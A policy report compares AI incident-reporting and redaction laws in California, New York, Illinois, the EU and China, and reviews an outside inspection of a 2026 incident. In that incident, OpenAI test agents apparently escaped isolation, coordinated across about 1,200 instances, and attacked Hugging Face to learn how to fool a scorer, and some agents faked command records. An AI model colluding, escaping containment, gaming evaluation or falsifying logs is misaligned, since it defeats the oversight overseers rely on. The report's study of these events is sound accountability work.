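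From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't set a minimum size for the categories, so Cal OES will have to work out how to keep a small total from revealing one developer's incident.

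Cal OES may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if that rule doesn't require sending anything to California. If the White House's planned reporting process qualified and turned out to be secret, the state could stop receiving reports from every developer that chose it.

### Redacting published documents

SB 53 also requires developers to publish documents, including a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model. Developers may redact these where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The public safety ground fits information hazards well. For example, a developer could describe a test for dangerous biology knowledge but withhold the questions.

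A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is a good rule for hazardous material because a note such as "we removed two prompts that draw out weapons information" shows readers that something is missing, and the exception covers cases where even the note would help an attacker. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to routinely compare the redacted document with the full one, so a company could remove an embarrassing result and cite "public safety" with little risk.

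These rules apply to what developers publish, not to the incident reports they file with the state. An incident report therefore carries no marked redactions, so an official can't tell whether a developer left a prompt out of its short statement because the prompt was dangerous or because nobody thought to mention it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and nearly the same redaction rule (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Staff there are probably used to handling companies' confidential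 records, but probably not AI answers about pathogens.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, but New York's rules for sharing reports are looser. Its office may pass reports to unspecified "other governmental entities" and "may consider" the security risks when it does so, whereas California's officials must consider them. This helps if the office needs to reach a federal laboratory quickly, but it leaves more to officials' judgement. The Act keeps a report exempt from New York's records law after the office passes it to another government body, a situation California's law does not address.

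In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the Act's sponsor lists wider access to incident reports as one of the Act's advantages over California's law. The new office can also make rules, which it could use to require encrypted submission or a separate field for hazardous content, neither of which is in the statute. The office's first annual report is due in 2028.

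The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both offices must strongly consider the security risks before passing on a report, as in California. The first annual report is due by January 2029. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical in the three states.

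Illinois's law adds an outside reader for the redacted material. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may ban notes and copies. This is a sensible form of tiered access, and it avoids creating another archive that someone could steal.

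The auditor can see more than the state does, because when the agency or the attorney general asks for the audit report, the developer may give them a redacted copy. The same law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that the state would sometimes hold them. The auditor's job doesn't include incident reports, which come under a different part of the Act.

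### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting systems. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of these systems will have to report to the authorities in the country where the incident happened.

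Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because one serious injury is enough, the EU will receive reports of many events that the American states' laws don't cover. But the definition leaves out near misses.

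Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report disrupted infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and most other incidents within 15. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later investigation of the causes. An engineer who patched a jailbreak within an hour could break this rule if the patch destroyed evidence. She could avoid this by first saving a copy of the old version and sending the authorities a one-line notice.

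For general-purpose models, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to report incidents, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to report the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. First reports are due within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

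The root-cause analysis is the hazardous part of a report under the Code. It is supposed to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs used and any way around the safeguards. If the incident began with a jailbreak, the analysis could include the prompt and the model's answer. Leaking a complete European report could therefore be far more dangerous than leaking a Californian one, so the EU's confidentiality rules matter more.

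Those rules are in Article 78, and they are stricter than a records exemption. Everyone involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they learn, to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities may ask only for data that are strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. Under this article and the Code, the developer keeps the long-term copy and the government has a reason to delete its own. The deletion requirement is probably the best rule in any of these laws for a weapons transcript, though much depends on how long officials decide they need a file.

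Article 78 preserves the authorities' duties to exchange information and warn people, and it lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The Act doesn't set levels of access, a channel for submitting reports or a method of redaction, and it has no equivalent of the annual incident reports that the three states must write. Anyone can ask the Commission for documents under a separate 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse on grounds such as public security, but unlike the American laws, EU law doesn't exempt incident reports as a class.

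Signatories to the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and unlike SB 53, the Code doesn't require them to describe what they removed.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, along with a reporting template. The draft explains what counts as indirect harm, for instance when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models in November. That winter, a Future of Life Institute survey found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents, though the companies may have unpublished internal procedures.

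### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) deal with illegal content in Article 14. A provider that discovers such content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the relevant authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. These duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. The rules were not designed for catastrophic risks, but an answer about making a weapon would probably count as illegal content.

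Article 19 of the same measures requires officials who inspect these services to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. It doesn't mention dangerous technical content, which would be protected only if it fell into one of those categories. Z.ai, an AI developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had its own 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biology and cyber attacks, with named points of contact.

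A 2021 Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities goes much further in restricting who may receive a report. Companies must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. With few exceptions, people who find flaws may not publish them before a fix is available, and they may not disclose unpublished flaws to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under this regulation. If it does, a researcher in Shanghai could tell an American developer about an unpublished flaw in its model but couldn't tell an international clearinghouse.

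### The laws compared

The EU column covers general-purpose models, and the Chinese one covers the 2023 measures on generative AI.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Relevant authorities |
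| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Promptly |
| Public access to reports | Exempt | Exempt, even after the office passes them to other government bodies | Exempt | Case by case | No right of access in the measures |
| Who may get the report next | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | EU and national authorities; some foreign regulators | Not specified |
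| Security risks before passing it on | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them | General duty of confidentiality | Duty to keep state, trade and personal secrets |
| Official statistics | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | None required | None required |
| Limits on staff access | Internal-use reports only | Internal-use reports only | Internal-use reports only | No levels; general security duty | None |

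None of these laws provides for a grading scale, a hazard label or separate versions of a report for different readers. They all leave room for internal procedures, so a receiving body could add all three.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

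### Is the tester's jailbreak reportable?

Nobody has used the tester's prompt pattern to hurt anyone, and it fits none of the four kinds of incident in SB 53. The tester did not touch the weights, no risk has materialised and nobody has died. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer, but here a person tricked a model. A, B and C therefore do not have to report the pattern, and neither does any other developer that discovers it.

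The result is nearly the same in the EU, because the models' answers have not led to any of the listed harms. But signatories to the Code also give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable, and they must update it if something seriously undermines that explanation. The Code gives near misses as an example. A pattern that reliably defeats a model's biology safeguards might well qualify, in which case A would have to revise its report if it had signed the Code. The AI Office would then learn about the jailbreak from the revised report, even if nobody filed an incident report.

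The answers change if the facts do:

| What happens | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The tester finds the pattern and nobody is harmed | Not reportable | No incident report, but perhaps an update to the model report |
| A user follows one of the answers and is seriously injured | Still not reportable, because the harm is far below the catastrophic level | Reportable, within 15 days under the Code |
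| An attacker uses the answers in a weapon that kills 60 people | Reportable within 15 days, unless similar information was already public | Reportable, within 10 days under the Code |
| An employee at C reveals that C knows about the pattern and has ignored it | A protected report, if her job covers these risks and she reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger | She can report a suspected breach to the AI Office confidentially |

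In California, C's employee may have a legal right to report the jailbreak, while C has no duty to report it. SB 53 protects staff who warn about a danger before anything has happened, and exempts their reports from public records requests. Neither provision covers the tester, because she doesn't work for any of the developers.

The tester can still use Cal OES's portal, which is open to the public, but the agency doesn't have to review her report. Since her finding isn't a critical safety incident, the state might not be able to rely on SB 53's exemption if a journalist asked for the report. It would probably have to argue, under a general clause of the records act, that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The state should win that argument easily for a working weapons jailbreak, but the tester has no guarantee when she files that her report will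 stay secret.

She should therefore send the state a short description without the prompt or the transcripts, and offer the rest once an official has confirmed in writing how the agency will protect it. SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement.

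## Can outsiders check an incident when its details are withheld?

If a receiving body keeps the dangerous parts of a report secret, everyone else has to trust its account of them. A partial remedy is to let an outsider read the full records and publish conclusions without the sensitive material. OpenAI arranged such an inspection after its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

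### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI asked two outside groups to study how the agents had behaved. METR is a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause disasters, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

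OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked for:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

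Outsiders can't easily tell even the dates. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, gives them as 7 to 13 July. The difference is small in practice, because the team saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

The team's main records were a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model.

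At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written the 15 messages about the attack, and found three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent in the set.

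One miss in 100 still leaves room for some missing agents. If a share *p* of the messages came from agents outside the set, the chance of at most one miss is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.7%. So the sample is enough to support the claim that agents in the set wrote over 95% of the messages, but METR's "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample supports.

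Other inspectors could use this test, because it needs only two records of the same events. A company that wanted to hide an agent would have to remove it from both. Here OpenAI supplied both records, so the test was better at catching careless omissions than deliberate ones.

### What OpenAI removed

METR and Redwood had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

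The statement is there for the case where OpenAI removes something important and won't let METR describe the gap. METR would then have to word the statement differently. Readers still wouldn't know what was missing, but they would know not to rely on the conclusions. These are the gaps that METR does note:

| What is missing | Reason given |
|---|---|
| All but 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had over 100, and it paraphrased some of the rest | Intellectual property |
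| Some of how OpenAI trained and used the main model | Intellectual property |
| Figures on the length of transcripts and the size of the test runs | Intellectual property |
| Parts of several agents' names and small parts of some messages | Intellectual property |
| How often the agents' computers reset themselves, how METR counted the resets, and some of what the agents learned about them | Intellectual property |
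| How METR adjusted its timeline for resets | Intellectual property |
| Some of the search terms OpenAI used to select transcripts | They name outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident |
| The names of an account and several outside services in the agents' reasoning | None |

METR adds that it may have rounded the figures in its chart of resets, in a way it deliberately does not describe.

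None of these reasons is that a detail would help an attacker. OpenAI may also have removed hazardous details, because the statement does not cover removals that didn't affect the conclusions. METR published a fair amount about the attack, and Hugging Face had already published its own technical account in July.

One redaction removes part of an argument. METR first estimated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, then lowered the figure to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change. Readers can check the revision only roughly, using the sample of 100 messages, two of which METR attributed to activity lost in a reset.

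A clean statement is worth more if the inspectors were free to issue a bad one. Let *p* be the chance that a company has removed something important without a note, and *r* the chance that the inspectors would report it if it had. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance that something important is missing despite a clean statement is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer removed something important from the published account. If inspectors would report such a removal 90% of the time, a statement that reports none lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would report it only half the time, the chance is still about 11%. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledges that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. It does not explain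 whether OpenAI could have removed an unfavourable statement.

These terms were still looser than those of METR's earlier review of how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for misuse. METR (2025) did that review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers a longer period, starting with the first messages between agents in May, and includes some embarrassing facts. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It hired advisers, including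 the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

METR could not confirm any of this. It didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and its scope didn't include checking the report's claims or OpenAI's handling of the incident. Readers therefore have two reports, published on the same day, that don't verify each other. They can still compare the two where they overlap.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ most clearly over motive. OpenAI's introduction describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest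 hour, and 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer, though METR did not have time to check those classifications closely. Even so, the finding corrected press accounts from July, which said the agents were stealing answers. It relied on reasoning that only people with access to the transcripts could read.

The reports also disagree on smaller points. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI writes that an agent found 14. They may be counting different things, but readers can't tell without the logs. METR also writes that when OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the affected system on 6 July, the move erased the earlier messages. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old system's storage. If that storage includes the messages, later investigators could still check what the agents were doing in June.

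Journalists noticed other gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The report also contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face, the victim, published more technical detail than OpenAI in a report a few pages shorter, including lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

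Safety is a stronger reason to withhold code than to withhold the prompt. The prompt's wording is unlikely to be dangerous, since the test comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or adapt. METR does report that the instructions told agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used another method. But without the exact wording, other researchers can't test whether a different instruction would have changed the agents' behaviour.

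### What the investigators could not examine

A month before its report, METR had described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see what changes. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

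At OpenAI, the team got transcripts and interviews but not the main model or its training data. It therefore could not determine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions probably matter most for preventing another incident.

Critics objected that OpenAI had left out the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and that a company under investigation should not choose the questions. Some argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. These objections are mostly fair, but OpenAI did not cause every limit, and it loosened some. On 3 August the team offered to go ahead with incomplete data if it could state the limitation. OpenAI accepted because gathering everything would take much longer, but it supplied most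 of the missing transcripts after tests showed how much was absent.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and in one case did not say clearly that an agent had disguised malicious code. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. Running some of the analysis on another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to share its raw transcripts with a rival.

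The agents had also faked records of commands in at least 96 transcripts. As far as METR could see, all of these fakes were small, obvious tests. An inspector can therefore receive an unredacted transcript that is still inaccurate.

METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, which kept the transcripts inside the company but meant the team could not go back to check details after it left. METR acknowledges this in several footnotes. In one, it says it could not confirm whether an agent that seemed ready to risk its own task for the group had gone ahead. Inspectors of hazardous records should also work on site, keep their notes in a locked file there, and have a right to return until their report is final.

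### How accident investigators handle protected records

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the country. It can subpoena records, and the airline and manufacturer do not choose it. They take part because the NTSB needs their engineers, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause.

The most sensitive evidence in an air crash investigation is often the cockpit voice recording. American law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to publish the audio, partly to protect the crew. A small group that can include experts from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union listens to the recording and writes a transcript. The NTSB then publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, so the public can compare its conclusions with the published transcript without hearing the audio.

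A similar rule covers trade secrets. The NTSB may publish them when necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. When Boeing shared non-public details of the investigation into a 737 MAX door panel that blew out in flight in 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled the investigators' access and made the final decisions about non-public information.

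An AI inspector could adopt the NTSB's powers more easily than its practice of publishing transcripts. A cockpit transcript seldom helps anyone crash an aircraft, but a jailbreak transcript would show readers how to repeat the jailbreak. METR's notation for paraphrases is more useful here. METR puts curly brackets around each paraphrase of an agent's reasoning and angle brackets around any part it isn't sure it understood. OpenAI had limited quotation to protect its intellectual property, but the same notation would work for a weapons answer. An inspector could write that the model {gives a correct next step} and leave out the step.

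### Inspecting the tester's file

In the case of the tester who found the pattern that works on three developers' models, the public would never see the transcripts or the specialist's notes. An inspector could still check whether the receiving body had graded and handled the report properly:

1. She gets a list of every record in the file, including the ones the body thinks irrelevant.
2. She reads the file on the body's own system, with a second biology specialist to read the transcripts.
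3. She compares the archive with records that the body doesn't control, such as the tester's own copy and the developers' logs.
4. She writes her conclusions before anyone removes anything.
5. The body proposes removals and labels each one as a hazard, a trade secret or personal information.
6. She publishes the result, with a statement of how the removals affect each conclusion.

Here is what the statement might look like:

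> The inspector read the whole file. The body withheld the prompt and all the transcripts because they are hazardous. Readers therefore cannot check the finding, based on two specialists' judgement, that most of the biology was correct. The body withheld only one other detail, the tester's name, which affects no finding.

This goes further than METR's single sentence. It shows readers which findings they can check and which they must take on trust, and it rules out even small unrecorded removals. The labels let the inspector object if the body calls something hazardous when it is only embarrassing. METR reports that OpenAI's reason was usually intellectual property, but it doesn't assess whether that reason was justified.

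The inspector could also publish a hash of the file she read. She and the second specialist would be two more people who could leak the transcripts, so it would make sense to inspect only a sample of cases.

### When the company picks the inspector

A company that chooses its inspector also chooses which incidents get inspected. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. But a developer that finds a jailbreak in its private logs can choose not to invite an inspector. Neither California's reporting rules nor Illinois's audits would fill that gap. Even if every inspection were reassuring, outsiders would learn little about the incidents that nobody inspected.

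An invited inspector also can't establish fault if that question is outside the inspection's scope. METR's report helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing, but that review is internal.

An inspector cannot be sure she has everything when only the company knows what exists. METR relied on OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. The best check on such assurances is evidence from someone else. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR did compare one point, and its transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. A fuller inspection could take a random sample of actions from Hugging Face's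 logs, which OpenAI could not have edited, and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

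## Does withholding details prevent more harm than it causes?

An inspector can check whether a receiving body followed its own secrecy rules, but the rules themselves may be wrong. When the body keeps a detail from attackers, it usually also keeps it from people who could have used it to protect someone.

### A rule for releasing a detail

A body should release a detail to a group if the harm that the group would prevent with it is greater, on average, than the harm that would come from misuse or leaks. As a formula, release the detail if

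b × H > m × K

Here b is how much the group would lower the chance of a serious attack by acting on the detail, and H is the harm that attack would have done. m is how much the release would raise the chance of an attack through misuse or a leak, and K is the harm of that attack. Both b and m include only changes caused by the release, so if attackers already have the detail, m is about 0, however frightening the detail is.

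This example uses the tester's report at the point when A has blocked her prompt pattern, B is testing a block and C has not replied. The numbers are invented. Suppose that if the body shared nothing, there would be a 2% chance that someone else would find the pattern within a year and use it in a serious attack. Suppose too that every attack would do the same harm, so H and K cancel and only b and m matter.

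The two audiences are the public and 20 safety engineers at the three developers. If each engineer has the same invented 1% chance of leaking the details in a year as before, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. For simplicity, a leak counts as publication, though a leaked copy might reach only a few people.

| Detail | Audience | b (percentage points) | m (percentage points) | Decision |
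|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 20 engineers | 1.5 | 18% of 3 = 0.55 | Release |
| Exact prompt | Public | 0.3 | 3 | Withhold |
| General weakness | 20 engineers | 0.6 | 18% of 0.4 = 0.07 | Release |
| General weakness | Public | 0.2 | 0.4 | Withhold for now |

In the two rows for the public, the engineers already have the prompt and have cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, so other readers can reduce it by at most another 0.5 percentage points.

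Giving the engineers the prompt is not worthwhile if too many people get it. With about 70 readers instead of 20, and no benefit from the additional 50, the chance of a leak reaches 50% and m rises to equal b. It is also not worthwhile if the engineers could build the block without the prompt, or if they would read it and do nothing.

Publishing the prompt makes sense only if it is less than a tenth as dangerous as assumed. That could be true if the prompt is already on a popular forum or no longer works on any model.

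Telling the engineers about the weakness is the better choice however likely a leak is. Even if a leak were certain, m would be 0.4, still below 0.6. Withholding it would be better only if the engineers would learn almost nothing from being told, and then the choice would hardly matter.

The close decision is whether to tell the public about the weakness. Once C's fix has passed, m might fall to 0.1, and the body should then publish. It should publish earlier if enough small developers would read the notice and fix the same weakness.

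Nobody can measure b or m accurately. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 report on a dispute over bird flu research, says that there is no accepted method for calculating such probabilities and that analysts can reach different but equally valid conclusions. So the formula is mostly useful for showing where people disagree. In the bird flu dispute, experts who had read the same papers disagreed about both sides of the formula.

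### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Two groups with US government funding wrote the H5N1 bird flu papers, for which the United States could not set up managed access in time. In 2011 they made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier had also presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

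The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, read both papers that autumn. It could not stop publication, but its members unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. On 20 December 2011 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the recommendation to redact the details and said the government was "working to establish a mechanism" to give them to people with a legitimate need. Officials had therefore asked for the redaction before they had a way to distribute the missing parts.

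Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that both journals' editors were reserving judgement until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the details. It also said that John Steinbruner, a security scholar, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realised that the government would need a system for sharing them, which it still didn't have. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals had agreed in principle to redact the studies on condition that the government created such a system.

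In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, then discussed who would qualify for access to the withheld details, who would run the system, how it would send the details securely and whether the details would stay secret. They saw no practical way to set up such a system soon. They also noted that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods weren't new. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently public health workers needed the findings.

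Limiting access also triggered export controls, which obstructed the people the access system was supposed to serve. Basic research is normally exempt from these controls, but only while researchers share it openly. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit access, both American and Dutch controls applied, as GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains. When the board met again in March, officials had to obtain special licences from both governments so that international experts could read the revised papers, and the experts could see only paper copies that they had to return.

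Under a 2011 WHO framework, countries share flu virus samples and receive some of the benefits of the research. If the United States had withheld results from countries where H5N1 was circulating, those countries might have stopped sending samples.

On 29 and 30 March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out how the two sides differed over Fouchier's paper:

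| | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger (m) | The data would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible | The data were "immediately and directly enabling", because the virus seemed to be both |
| Benefit (b) | Knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Natural viruses might evolve differently, and surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous one in time |

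Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, thought officials had biased the meeting. He called the information the board received "one-sided" in a letter reported in CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. The members had heard how important the findings were for surveillance but got no briefing on how well existing surveillance worked. In terms of the formula, officials had argued for a large b without giving the board the evidence needed to check it.

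NIH's director accepted the board's advice in April. Collins (2012) justified publication in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, citing the papers' value for surveillance and the low risk of direct misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier needed Dutch approval, and *Science* published his paper in June.

### Why the access plan failed

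The official documents and the board members give somewhat different reasons for the reversal. The board's findings stress that the revised papers looked less dangerous and more useful than the originals. Michael Imperiale, a member, told NPR that officials had said a system for sharing with only some people wouldn't be possible, so the choice was to publish everything or nothing. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes another member, Kenneth Berns, as saying that "no agency was willing to take it on".

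Both reasons were probably real. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never said how much weight it gave each factor, so the case can't prove that the lack of a system for sharing sensitive findings with selected people forced publication. But it does show that this lack removed an option that both the board's majority and its minority considered a critical need for the government, even though they disagreed about the danger of Fouchier's paper.

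The failed attempt also led *Nature* to announce that it would not consider redacting key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers in the future. *Science* took the opposite view and supported an international access system. A journal has less reason to cooperate next time if it has delayed a paper for months while officials looked for a solution, then published it unredacted anyway.

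A body that receives AI incident reports has an easier job than the US government had in 2012. The engineers who can block a jailbreak work at a fairly small number of known companies, while flu surveillance depends on laboratories all over the world. Hiding the bird flu researchers' methods was also of limited value because they were mostly known already, whereas a jailbreak prompt may be new.

But an AI body could face the same export problem. Under American rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A weapons transcript about a listed pathogen might contain such information, though the prompt that produced it probably wouldn't. The body should ask its lawyers now whether it may show such a transcript to a British specialist, because in 2012 officials had to sort out licences while people around the world waited for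 an answer.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Much of the argument for openness comes from software, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that AI researchers can't assume the same for their own work. They argue that the balance depends on factors that vary by field. Attackers gain less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain more if publication brings more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute.

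Their factors give very different results for two parts of the tester's report:

| Factor | Exact prompt | Biology transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Perhaps, if others can find the pattern | Partly, depending on what is in libraries and other models |
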